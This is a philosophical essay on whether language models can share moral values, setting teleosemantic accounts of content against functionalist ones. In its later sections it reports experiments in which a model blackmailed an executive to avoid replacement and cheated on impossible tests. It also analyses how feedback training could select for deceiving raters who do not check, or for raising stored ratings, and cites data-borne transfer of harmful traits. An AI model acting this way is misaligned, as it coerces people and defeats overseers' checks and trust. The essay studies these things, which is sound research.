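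Suikkanen thinks that a judgement has a similar weakness if it can motivate only with the help of a third state, the desire to do as one ought. It will fail to motivate anyone in whom that desire is weak, and natural selection would have had trouble making the desire strong and constant in everyone, since even hunger comes and goes. People also sometimes fail to connect their mental states. A business owner may know that firms usually fail after three months of decline, and that her own firm has declined for three months, without concluding that it will probably fail. In the same way, someone could have both the judgement and the desire and not put them together. The direct mechanism needs only a general tendency towards coherence. Because of cases like the depressed carer, Suikkanen rejects the idea that judgements contain motivation, but allows that evolution may have added the third state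 as a backup.

Suikkanen presents this as a modest argument. It assumes there is something incoherent about judging that one ought to act but not being moved to, which is exactly what externalists deny. The amoralist seems cold, but his attitudes don't obviously conflict with one another.

Even if the argument succeeds, it explains the direct connection by its benefits to creatures that had to act on their judgements. Pretraining does not reward a model for acting on judgements. If a state helps a base model give "wrong" the right probability after "Cruelty to animals is", the loss is the same whether or not that state could affect an order for cages. A model might therefore learn from human text which things people judge to be wrong without acquiring the mechanism that makes those judgements motivate people.

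### What makes a state directive

Many states cause behaviour without directing it. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished the cause that triggers behaviour from the "structuring" cause, which explains why that trigger leads to that behaviour. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates his theory with a bird that pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty and learns to eat them. From then on, a visual state triggers the pecking. Learning connected that state to pecking because the state occurred when red pellets were in view, and this correlation is the structuring cause. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) explains that for Dretske, such learning gives the state the function of indicating whatever it was recruited to indicate.

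That gives the bird's state descriptive content and a role in action, but it doesn't explain what the bird's movements are for. Shea explains this using task functions. A task function is roughly an outcome that a system can reliably produce in varied conditions and that has become established through natural selection, learning or helping the system to survive. A state has the directive content "produce C" if its producing C helps to explain how the system performs its task functions. It has the descriptive content "C is the case" if the explanation instead relies on C being the case when the state occurs, whether or not the state caused C.

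One state can both describe and direct, like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. When someone holds out her right arm, the motor command has directive content because it helps her by raising the arm. The same command has descriptive content for muscles in her legs and pelvis, which tense before the arm moves, relying on the command as a sign that the arm is about to go up.

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that a directive representation, unlike a mere trigger, must be able to bring about its outcome through different behaviours. Someone who needs one more ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, and her intention explains why she ends up with the ingredient in each case. The heart's contractions send nutrients round the body, and a nerve cell in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract, but neither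 involves an instruction. The heart, for example, can circulate nutrients only by pumping.

Ward also requires the state to make a specific contribution to the outcome, so that small changes in the state make small changes in what happens. The parts of the brain that keep us upright help us throw a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they help with almost everything else too. The flexibility never has to be used, so a brain state that has always produced the same grasping movement can still represent grasping if it would produce a grasp with other fingers after an injury.

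This test depends on how finely we divide behaviour. If beating 80 times a minute and 90 times a minute are different behaviours, even the heart has several ways to circulate blood. Ward suggests we could count only the differences that matter to the explanation, or only those that matter to the mechanism that uses the state, and acknowledges that both answers have problems. Other philosophers seem to hold the opposite view, that a signal is directive when its receiver always responds the same way. The two views can fit together, as with the hen's food call, which always brings the chicks to her although each chick takes whatever path it needs.

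Ward's account concerns what a state can cause now, but she notes that a teleosemanticist could also require the state to have the function of bringing about the outcome. To direct a model to protect hens, a state would then have to be able to make the model protect them in several ways, such as ordering roomier cages, calling a vet or reporting a worker who beats them. The state's history would also have to explain why it has this effect.

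A state that makes a model condemn cruelty also has some flexibility, because the model can condemn something by writing "wrong", "indefensible" or "nobody should do this". The state might therefore direct the model to write a condemnation, by Ward's own test. But pretraining gives little reason to think that this is its function. The text already exists, and the state lowers the loss only when the writer actually wrote a condemnation, which is what marks the state as a description on Shea's account.

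### Learning from what outputs bring about

Butlin uses a related difference to decide which trained systems are agents. He begins with AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which a system gets an input, gives an output and then receives the correct output for comparison. It developed internal patterns that occurred with pictures of pandas, and training connected these patterns to the label "panda" because they occurred with those pictures. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions for agency, just as the bird does. But it doesn't seem to pursue anything, so Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak.

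Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement. Nobody gave DQN the correct moves. It received only the picture on the screen and the change in its score, and each move affected the next picture. A move could score nothing and still be necessary for reaching a much higher score later. DQN handled this by correcting its estimates with an error term:

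R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a farm model earns 1 point immediately and nothing later for ordering cramped cages. Roomy cages earn nothing at first, but they lead to a situation where the best action earns 3. Say the model has learned the value of that later action but still estimates roomy cages at 0. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. The estimate for roomy cages then rises towards 2.7, passing the 1 point for cramped ones, so the model learns to order roomy cages because of what they lead to.

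Butlin holds that an agent is something that has learned to produce its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning how much they contribute to later success. A program trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves might play exactly as well, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. The moves are in the training data because they were useful, but the copy's own training depends only on whether it matches them. DQN remains an agent even if engineers stop it learning, because its past learning still explains its moves. That history gives DQN as a whole a goal, in addition to the functions of its parts.

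*Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on an AI forum, makes a similar distinction. According to the post, a predictor that is graded immediately during training has no apparent incentive to take intermediate steps, while a system that must make thousands of moves before it scores has to learn almost nothing but how to take such steps.

Engineers often call any network trained by reinforcement an "agent". *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* objects that this assumes, without argument, that the network is an agent, and recommends the neutral word "policy". Butlin gives an argument for the label, but it will mainly persuade people who already think that history matters, since DQN and its copy could behave identically. A functionalist who found the same internal organisation in both would have no reason to treat them differently.

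Other critics set stricter conditions for agency. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models aren't agents because they only produce tokens according to learned statistical patterns and lack any meaning of their own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that agency may require learning through interaction with the physical world. The first argument describes how a model produces outputs but doesn't address which results training selected those outputs for. DQN also computes its moves from learned numbers, and it learned without interacting with the physical world. If its long detours towards a higher score count as pursuing a goal, neither fact rules out that a language model can pursue one too.

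### Four kinds of training

A base model fails Butlin's test because its predictions during pretraining don't affect the text it receives next. It therefore can't learn to choose one word in order to make a later one possible. When people use the model to write, its words do become part of its input. An ability to steer the text would then be useful, but training never rewarded it. Even if a model anticipates several words ahead, it might do so only because this improves its prediction of the next word.

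Butlin seems to have softened this verdict in a 2024 paper. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, teaching slides that summarise the paper, he now treats chatbots without further training as borderline cases because a model may be able to learn systematically within a conversation.

Training on example answers has the same structure as pretraining, but it can produce very general dispositions. *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals* describes models trained on examples of a particular policy, such as preferring risky options. The models could then describe the policy in words, for instance by saying that they take risks, although the training data never described it. (Such reports may not match conduct, and *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated motivation with their effort and performance.)

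If the same state led to many kinds of risky choices, it could pass Ward's test but would still fail Butlin's, because training rewarded the model for matching the choices in the examples, not for the gambles' outcomes. The model would have learned the same thing if every gamble had lost. Likewise, a model trained on a kind farmer's orders would learn the same thing even if the cages he preferred were breaking the hens' legs without his knowledge.

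Feedback training is harder to classify because a whole answer usually gets a single score. Butlin says that systems for "bandit" problems, where a system repeatedly chooses between options with different payoffs but its choices don't change the situation it faces next, aren't generally agents. If we count a model's whole answer as one choice, feedback training looks like a bandit problem, since the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. If we count each token as a choice, earlier tokens do change the situation, and the model can learn to open an answer in a way that prepares for a good ending. According to the slides, Butlin counts chatbots with this training as agents because of this second view, but notes that the training covers one prompt at a time, not a whole conversation.

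A model trained this way might learn to mention the price of roomy cages early so that its recommendation at the end sounds more reasonable. It would have learned to produce an effect within its answer, but not to make hens healthier next month.

The case for agency is clearest for models trained by reinforcement on tasks, at least when the tasks take many steps. A model that repairs a program may read files, run tests, find that its first idea was wrong and try another before it receives any reward. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that success in such tasks depends largely on the ability to keep returning to a target despite obstacles. This ability is close to the flexibility Ward requires. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and says that systems that use a model of their surroundings to search through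 possible futures can reasonably be described as acting for reasons.

The target in this example is a working program, which has nothing to do with cruelty. A farm model whose score rose when its orders led to fewer injuries would have a target closer to the letter-writer's. Even then, Butlin might not say that the model wanted the hens to be well. According to the slides, he uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man turns on every radio he finds but sees no good in doing so. The man's state causes him to act, but it doesn't seem to be an ordinary desire. People use their ordinary desires in reasoning about what to do, and the ways they acquire and revise those desires tend to make them fit together. The letter-writer's concern for hens affects how she feels about dogs, and she is ashamed when she buys cheap eggs. A farm model's target could lack such connections,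 as the man's urge to turn on radios does.

### Copying without wanting to copy

Children plausibly learn many of their values by copying people, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that models imitate in a very different way. People imitate others because they want to, consciously or not, and Byrnes traces this motivation to reward signals in the brain. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire starts doing it, and less likely if someone you despise does.

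People also have to turn what they observe into something they can do. Watching a skateboarder teaches us what to expect to see, but to skateboard we have to control our own muscles. Pretraining skips this step. When the next letter in a text is "a", the algorithm makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context, and this process involves no wish to resemble the writer.

To show what the wish adds, Byrnes imagines that you see Ahmed queue for ice cream. If you had no social drives, you would learn that queuing gets people ice cream, and you would join the queue only if you already wanted some. Most people also pick up a sense of what is normal or admirable from what others do. The letter-writer may have learned her horror of cruelty from a grandmother she adored, but might not have learned it from a neighbour she disliked. A base model, by contrast, learns from the grandmother and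 the cockfighter in the same way.

But a model without any wish to imitate could still have the wishes it imitates. Byrnes accepts this for current language models, and writes that human-like desires "come along for the ride" because they underlie human-like behaviour. A reader commenting on *Agency is not a natural kind* writes that the psychology of the characters a base model produces is a fairly good copy of ours.

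The argument that learning by imitation makes a value motivate resembles Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that a model will represent the situation behind a text. Suppose a long novel follows someone like the letter-writer. She buys free-range eggs, stops a neighbour who is beating a dog and walks out of a party when a guest boasts about a cockfight. A model could predict each scene separately, or it could use a single state that represents her concern for animals and combine it with what she knows to predict her next action. The single state takes fewer parameters and works in scenes unlike any in the training text. It would help produce the character's actions in much the same way that concern for animals would help produce a real person's.

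A novelist can understand a murderer without killing anyone because she has motives of her own, and her understanding affects only what she writes. A base model may have no other motives to restrain the characters it imitates. If we connected it to a farm's ordering system and asked it to continue the letter-writer's past orders, the state that predicted her concern would help determine which cages it ordered.

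This is the best reply to the view that imitation can't supply motivation, and I think it shows that a copied motive could affect conduct. But it doesn't show that the state's function is to protect animals. Pretraining kept the state because it fitted what such people write. If the records suggested that the letter-writer had stopped caring, a state with that function could stop affecting the orders and still be working properly, however badly the hens then fared, while a state whose function was to protect hens would have failed.

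Later training could give the state a new function. Dretske's bird could see red before it learned to peck in response. Similarly, feedback training could take a state that had served to predict what caring people write and connect it to the assistant's own answers. The result would depend on what the feedback rewarded.

Byrnes thinks that models get most of their ability from pretraining, and illustrates this with partly invented figures for the probability that a model correctly answers a hard mathematical problem: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after feedback training and 30% after task reinforcement. On these figures, the probability doubles about 156 times in pretraining and only about eight times afterwards. Eight doublings are still enough to pick out one pattern of behaviour from about 250. Later training could therefore add little to what a model can do and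 still determine which of the motives it has copied governs the assistant.

### What feedback on honesty selects for

Suppose developers use feedback training to make an assistant honest. Pretraining has already given the model states for predicting many kinds of speaker, including honest witnesses, salesmen who sound honest and courtiers who say whatever pleases. Feedback might strengthen a state that directs the model to be honest, to sound honest to raters or to get high ratings. Here "be honest" means giving answers that match the model's own information, and admitting it when that information runs out. Some invented cases show where these directives lead to different answers:

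| Situation | Be honest | Sound honest to raters | Get high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer asks for the legal minimum cage size, and raters look it up | Give the true figure | Give the true figure | Give the true figure |
| The model can't tell whether a new gas hurts hens, and raters mistake confidence for candour | Admit that it can't tell | Give a confident answer | Give a confident answer |
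| A farmer hopes to hear that his farm is humane, and raters reward a kind answer that they know is false | Point out the overcrowding | Point out the overcrowding | Reassure him |
| The model keeps a log that no rater will see | Record what happened | No guidance | No guidance |
| The model can change its stored ratings | No reason to change them | No reason to change them | Raise them |

If the training record contains only questions like the first, all three directives get the same scores, so the record can't determine which one the model has. This is another example of the indeterminacy of function.

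We can learn more from a record that includes harder questions. Suppose there are 1,000 questions. On 900 of them, the honest answer also sounds the most honest, and raters prefer it. On the other 100, a false answer sounds more honest than the true one. Raters check 60 of these and prefer the truth, but they fail to check the other 40 and prefer the falsehood. A state that always led to the honest answer would produce the preferred answer 960 times, and one that always led to the most honest-sounding answer would do so 940 times. If raters checked only 40 of the 100, the totals would be reversed. Raters who see only the answers can therefore still make honesty the more successful policy if they check carefully enough.

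A model with a state that predicted which answers the raters would check, and that chose its answers accordingly, would win all 1,000 times. Training would therefore tend to favour such a state, but only if the model can form one and its predictions are accurate enough. A model that can't tell careful raters from careless ones might do better by being honest.

Feedback strengthens every state through its effect on ratings, but as with the dogs trained to find explosives, this doesn't show that the state's directive is "get high ratings". Natural selection preserved every organ through its effect on reproduction, yet the heart's function is to pump blood, because that is how the heart contributed. Likewise, if a state raised ratings only by making answers honest, that supports the directive "be honest".

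Ward's test helps to identify the alternative, a state that directs the model to get high ratings. Such a state would lead the model to use different means with different raters, such as telling the truth to one who checks, giving a confident guess to one who doesn't, and flattering one who enjoys it. If the record shows that the same state earned rewards in all these ways, its successes have high ratings in common.

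Butlin's theory gives a different answer for the model as a whole, because it ties a system's goal to the reward that its learning promotes, which here is a high rating. Both answers could be correct. A newspaper that exists to make money may still employ a fact-checker whose job is to get things right, even when a false story would sell more copies. But if false answers keep scoring higher, further training will weaken the state that produces honest ones, just as the newspaper might dismiss its fact-checker.

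Raters also can't distinguish honesty that will last from honesty that will stop when it is no longer advantageous. Byrnes makes this point about niceness in general, arguing that both kinds look the same to raters, so feedback makes both more common. Adding harder questions helps only if systems with the two kinds of honesty would answer them differently while raters are still watching.

The unread log is outside the training record, but a state's function can still apply to it. If feedback kept a state because it produced honest answers, then a false entry in the log would be a failure of that state, just as a can opener fails when it doesn't open a can. If the state's function was to impress raters, a false entry would not be a failure, because no rater reads the log. We can learn from the training history which standard applies to the state, but we would have to read the log to find out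 whether the model met it.

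## Does sharing a value require the same history, or only the same causal role?

Suppose we find from the farm model's log that the model recorded every injury truthfully and gave orders that spared the hens whenever possible. A teleosemanticist would still ask what training had rewarded before saying what the states behind this conduct represent. A functionalist would look only at what those states do. The letter-writer's judgement that cruelty to animals is wrong is a state that becomes active when she sees a dog being beaten, leads her to further conclusions and makes her step in. According to functionalism, anything with a state that has these causes and effects shares her judgement, however it came to have that state.

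### A person made by lightning

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that separates the two views. Lightning destroys Davidson's body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson believed that Swampman had no thoughts, because he couldn't recognise friends he had never met or mean anything by words he had never learned.

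A replica of the letter-writer created by a lightning strike would pay extra for free-range eggs and stop a neighbour who was beating a dog. Functionalists would say that the replica shares her values completely. On Millikan's theory, it has no functions because it arose by accident, so it has no values either. Many people see this as a good reason to reject teleosemantic theories such as Millikan's.

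Millikan accepts that the replica would have no beliefs. She thinks human beings form a historical kind. On her view, we can learn about one human heart by studying others because all humans descend from the same ancestors. But the replica resembles us only by luck, so studying people gives us no grounds for predicting what it will do. A functionalist can answer that physics gives us those grounds, because an exact replica obeys the same physical laws as the original and so will do what the original would have done.

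David Papineau defends teleosemantics differently, by comparing it to the discovery that water is H₂O. That discovery is about what water is, not what people mean by the word. We can imagine a clear, drinkable liquid with some other chemistry, but this doesn't count against the discovery. Similarly, teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world, where every creature with beliefs has a history of selection. This defence becomes weaker if engineers start to build things that behave like believers but have very unusual histories.

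Shea also requires a history, but it can be short. On his account, the content of a system's states helps to explain why it succeeds at something, and at the moment of the lightning strike the replica has not succeeded at anything. But his task functions don't require natural selection, so the replica's states begin to acquire content once it has fed itself and learned from a few mistakes. The letter-writer's replica would therefore lack values at first, and people who met it would not notice when it acquired them.

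Computers allow a less miraculous version of the Swampman case. Copying a trained model doesn't create a Swampman, because the copy derives from the original. But suppose a company trains the farm model twice, with the same starting parameters, the same problems in the same order and the same random draws. In the first run, the score depends on the injuries vets find when they examine the hens. In the second, it depends on the injuries raters guess at from written reports, and the guesses happen to be right every time. The algorithm receives the same numbers in both runs, so the two resulting files are identical.

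Someone who looks to history could say that a state represents injuries in the first model and raters' guesses in the second. A functionalist will find this absurd, since a farmer could swap one model's file for the other's and nothing would ever change. Teleosemanticists can reply that both states represent injuries, because the guesses earned the right scores only by being correct, as with the dog trained to find explosives. Or they can maintain that the states represent different things and point out that the difference would matter if training resumed. The first time a rater guessed wrongly, further training would correct the first model but teach the second the rater's mistake. That difference is real, but it lies in how the company trains the models, not in the models themselves.

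### Content as a place in a network

Functionalists who give up history need another account of content. The usual one is conceptual role semantics, the view that a word or thought gets its content from its connections with other thoughts, with perception and with action. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished three kinds of connection. An "entry" leads from the world into thought, as when the letter-writer sees her neighbour hit a dog and thinks "That's wrong". An "inference" leads from one thought to another, as when she concludes that holding the dog still for him would also be wrong. An "exit" leads from thought to action, as when she crosses the road to stop him.

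No two people have the same connections between their concepts. The letter-writer's idea of cruelty leads her to think about eggs, and her neighbour's doesn't. If every connection counted, they would mean different things by "cruel" and so couldn't disagree about it. Defenders of the theory therefore count only the central connections, or accept that people's concepts are similar rather than identical. Either way, a model could share a concept with us to some degree, depending on which connections it has.

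Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this theory to language models in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They argued that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because a concept's role consists largely in how internal states relate to one another. We therefore have to examine a model's states to tell whether they have meaning, and can't infer it from the model's architecture, training text or training objective. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, the fact that pretraining rewards only prediction doesn't settle what a model's "harm" state is about.

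An obvious objection is that text can teach inferences but not entries or exits. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses a version that Bender and another linguist, Alexander Koller, published in 2020. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by cable, and a very intelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen a tree, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders. When the other islander invents a catapult and describes it, Bender and Koller expect that the octopus won't be able to follow. We could add that if an islander wrote "My neighbour is beating his dog", the octopus might well reply "That's wrong, stop him!", although it has never seen a dog and can't reach the neighbour.

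Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they doubt that it must be limited to learning patterns in the messages. A capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. In support, they cite an experiment in which models trained only on sequences from a hidden process developed internal states that matched the structure of that process.

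*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also describes a more direct test of whether a model that has learned from text can acquire an entry. Researchers showed GPT-3, a text-only model, small grids of 0s containing a single 1, with a few examples labelled with the direction of the 1. After examples of only north and east, the model could also answer for south and west. It learned quickly even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched the usual directions. In a similar test with colours, examples linking shades of red to numerical colour codes enabled the model to work out the codes for blues. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how directions and colours relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect that whole set of relations to something new.

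But a network's structure can't determine what the network is about, as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge, because different sets of properties can stand in the same relations. For example, in both morality and the rules of a chess club, if an act is forbidden, then it isn't permitted, and not doing it is required. To tell the two apart, we need to know that suffering and betrayal prompt moral judgements, and that people treat those judgements as reasons to act whether or not they belong to a club.

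Many current models take in images as well as text, and some control robots or order goods, so they have some links to the world beyond text. That weakens the general objection, but it doesn't show that the state behind a model's use of "wrong" is connected to those actions. A model that manages a farm could read reports, look at photographs and order cages, while its judgements about cruelty affected only its essays.

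### Moral words on another planet

How much this missing connection matters depends on what makes two people's moral words mean the same thing. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Its inhabitants call it "water". If one of them says "Water isn't H₂O", she isn't contradicting our chemists, because her word refers to XYZ.

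In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons designed a moral version of the Twin Earth thought experiment to argue against the realist Richard Boyd's view that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. Suppose people on Earth tend to call acts wrong for having bad consequences, while people on Moral Twin Earth tend to call acts wrong for breaching certain duties, perhaps because they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. People in both places use "wrong" to decide what to do and to criticise one another.

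Suppose we say that breaking a particular promise isn't wrong, and they say it is. On Boyd's view, we mean different things by "wrong", as we would by "water", so we don't really disagree. Horgan and Timmons expect most people to think that we do. If we do, the two words share a meaning even though different properties regulate their use, and the obvious explanation is that they play the same practical role.

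A language model could be in the opposite position. It learned the word "wrong" from our texts, so roughly the same things regulate its use of the word as regulate ours, but the word may have no practical role for it. Suppose some islanders have a word, "vorn", for exactly the acts that we call wrong. They apply it accurately but attach no importance to it, much as we might remark that a church is baroque. They never hold back from an act because it is vorn, or think worse of anyone who does it. We would hesitate to translate "vorn" as "wrong", even though the two words apply to the same acts.

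By the same reasoning, if a model's sorting of acts made no difference to its choices, it would not be judging any of them wrong, even if it sorted them exactly as we do. A model that condemned different acts, and acted accordingly, would be judging those acts wrong and disagreeing with us about which acts are wrong. This conclusion concerns the model's internal states. Its sentences can still get their meaning from English, as a recorded warning at a railway station does.

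The main reply to Horgan and Timmons is that people can disagree without meaning the same thing by their words. Suppose two cooks share a pot of soup. One says "It's salty", meaning too salty for her, and the other says "It isn't", meaning it's fine for him. Both are right, but they still disagree about whether to add salt, and they can't both get their way. David Copp, and later David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell, defended versions of this reply. We and the people of Moral Twin Earth might likewise use "wrong" for different properties and still disagree about how to live.

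If this reply works, a model's judgement could have the same descriptive content as the letter-writer's without having any practical role, and the model would be like the amoralist that externalists describe. But the reply explains the conflict by what each side is disposed to do, so a model with no such dispositions would not be in conflict with a bullfighting fan. Both sides in this debate therefore give us a reason to look for the practical role, whether as part of the meaning of "wrong" or as a separate part of sharing a value.

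### Representations and dispositions to act

To decide whether models have beliefs and desires, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal representations and whether they have stable enough dispositions to act. They are confident that models have internal representations. They take five conditions from different theories of representation: a state must carry information, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection. They think language models meet all five, at least to some degree.

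The condition about effects is the most important for a functionalist. A probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, but the activations might store only the list of moves, with the board computed by the probe. The experiment that flipped a piece rules this out, and researchers have used the same method to study grammar. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If changing the state for "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" more probable than "apples", the model was using that state.

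Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favourable evidence. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of separate rules of thumb. Other models learned that A is B but failed to infer that B is A. This failure matters for conceptual roles because anyone who has the idea of cruelty and knows that beating a dog is cruel can also give that as an example when someone asks what cruelty is.

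They are hesitant about action. They mention an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. An early version of ChatGPT that had already played the responder made higher offers when it later became the proposer. Coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks with little supervision, give stronger evidence because they often write out a plan and then follow it. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the code has a fault and wants to fix it.

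But *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives several reasons for caution. An agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and each session starts without memories of the last. Its behaviour also results from several layers of training and prompting that may conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein worry most that slightly rewording a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal.

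The point about where goals come from shouldn't trouble a functionalist. The letter-writer got her horror of cruelty from her grandmother, and a good secretary gets most of her goals at work from other people. Instability is a more serious objection, because a causal role covers what a state would do in many circumstances. If the farm model orders roomy cages when the manager writes "Please order cages" and cramped ones when he writes "Order cages, please", it has no state that plays the causal role of the letter-writer's judgement.

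Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible answers. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires, so that an agent playing chess in one conversation has no interest in the poetry written in another. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied behaviour. The model's concern for hens would be very short-lived on the first answer, while on the second the model would have a lasting desire unrelated to hens. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and expect that studying models' internal states will help to settle it.

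### Moral concepts inside fourteen models

Researchers have begun to do this for moral concepts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models and the seven assistants made from them. They used moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each concern and a similar number about breaches of convention. Blair tested the same distinction between moral and conventional breaches in psychopathic offenders.

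The researchers recorded each model's activations as it finished reading a scenario. To find the direction for "care", they took the average activation for the care scenarios, A, and subtracted the average for the comparison scenarios, B:

v = mean(A) − mean(B)

They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven base models, and for all five concerns, the directions separated the relevant posts from the comparison posts, so pretraining on text was enough to produce the directions. The separation was sometimes slight, even though the researchers chose the layer of the network where it was greatest. They report that a relevant post outscored a comparison post more than 55% of the time in every case, while chance would give 50%.

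Later training changed these directions differently across models. It made "care" stand out more in one of Meta's Llama models, and made all five concerns stand out less in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Yu and colleagues conclude that later training rewires an existing moral structure.

They also tested whether the directions affect models' answers by adding v to the activations or subtracting it, which is called steering. They gave the steered models a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted as expected, roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. Answers to questionnaires about personal values and politics also shifted in ways that fit the links psychologists have found in people.

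This is good evidence for the inferential part of a conceptual role. Changing the state for "care" changes the model's answers to many related questions, so the state is more than a label that a probe can read. But all the measured effects are ratings on questionnaires. A politician's aide who had studied the voters of one district could adjust every answer in the same way without caring about any of the issues. To find an exit from the state to action, the researchers would have to steer "care" in a model that was ordering cages and count how many it ordered.

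### Emotion concepts that change what a model does

Anthropic's study *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring conduct, though its subject is emotion. The researchers asked the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the average across all emotions to get an "emotion vector".

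These vectors respond to situations as well as to emotional language. In one test, a user says they took a painkiller and gives the dose. As the researchers raised only the dose, from safe to deadly, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply.

The researchers then compared the vectors with the model's preferences. They listed 64 activities, had the model choose one from every possible pair, and gave each activity a rating like those of chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while the correlation for "hostile" was −0.74. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector while the model was reading about an activity, its rating rose by 212 points on average. On the usual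 chess scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time over an alternative would then be chosen about 77% of the time. Adding "hostile" lowered ratings by 303 points.

The researchers also measured the model's behavior. In one simulation, an early version of the model worked as a company's email assistant and learned from the emails that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and weakening it lowered it to 0%. In another test, the model had to write programs for tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate", and about 70% when they strengthened it by the same amount. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account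 of the work, notes that the reasoning behind some of this cheating read as calm and methodical.

These vectors largely come from pretraining, so the study is strong evidence that a state learned from human text can affect more than a model's predictions of what people will write. The model learned from text about desperate people how desperation leads to action, and that connection carried over to the assistant's actions. A state representing cruelty could carry over in the same way.

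It's unclear whether it does, because desperation isn't a value judgement, and people often act against their values when they are desperate. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) says the evidence is about emotion concepts, not "complete artificial emotions". It also points out that the model has one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. The first set overlaps with the directions for characters in stories, so these states aren't specific to the assistant.

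In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even the functional comparison with human emotion overstates the similarity. In their view, emotions have two functions, interpreting a situation and reorganising how a person deals with it. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and readies the body for action, and these changes last for a while. Claude's vectors change the output, but the computation for each token keeps the same structure whichever vector is active. Goldenberg and Gross think the vectors affect the output in the same way as any other feature of the context.

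They also argue that a consistent vector for "afraid" looks more like a concept of fear than like fear itself, because in brain studies the same emotion produces different patterns on different occasions. This argument is weaker, because averaging over 1,200 stories will produce a single vector even if the individual cases differ widely.

Their main argument is about whether a model has emotions, and it applies only partly to values. The letter-writer's judgement needn't speed up her decisions or last as a mood, but it does have to remain hers when she is thinking about something else. A model's current activations may contain nothing that corresponds to this, since the emotion vectors mostly track whatever matters for the upcoming words. But Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish such passing states from lasting ones, which a model would store in its parameters. The letter-writer still cares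 about hens when she is asleep and not thinking about them. In a model, the lasting state would be whatever in the parameters makes the relevant activations appear each time hens are at stake.

### A preference learned from numbers

Functionalism and teleosemantics would usually lead to the same conclusion about a trained model, because training tends to keep internal states because of what they do. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues report a case where the two theories lead to different conclusions. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model, the student, to predict them. Before this training, a student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time. After training on numbers from an owl-loving teacher, it did so more than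 60% of the time, although this training data contained nothing about owls. Some students also picked up a teacher's tendency to give harmful answers.

The student model generally picked up the teacher's traits only if both came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explain that if two models start with nearly the same parameters, a small adjustment that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, so the student gains the teacher's other traits too. A student with a different starting point can learn to predict the same numbers without moving in that direction. So two models can train on the same data and end up with different preferences. This supports Piantadosi and Hill's claim that we can't work out a model's concepts from its training text alone.

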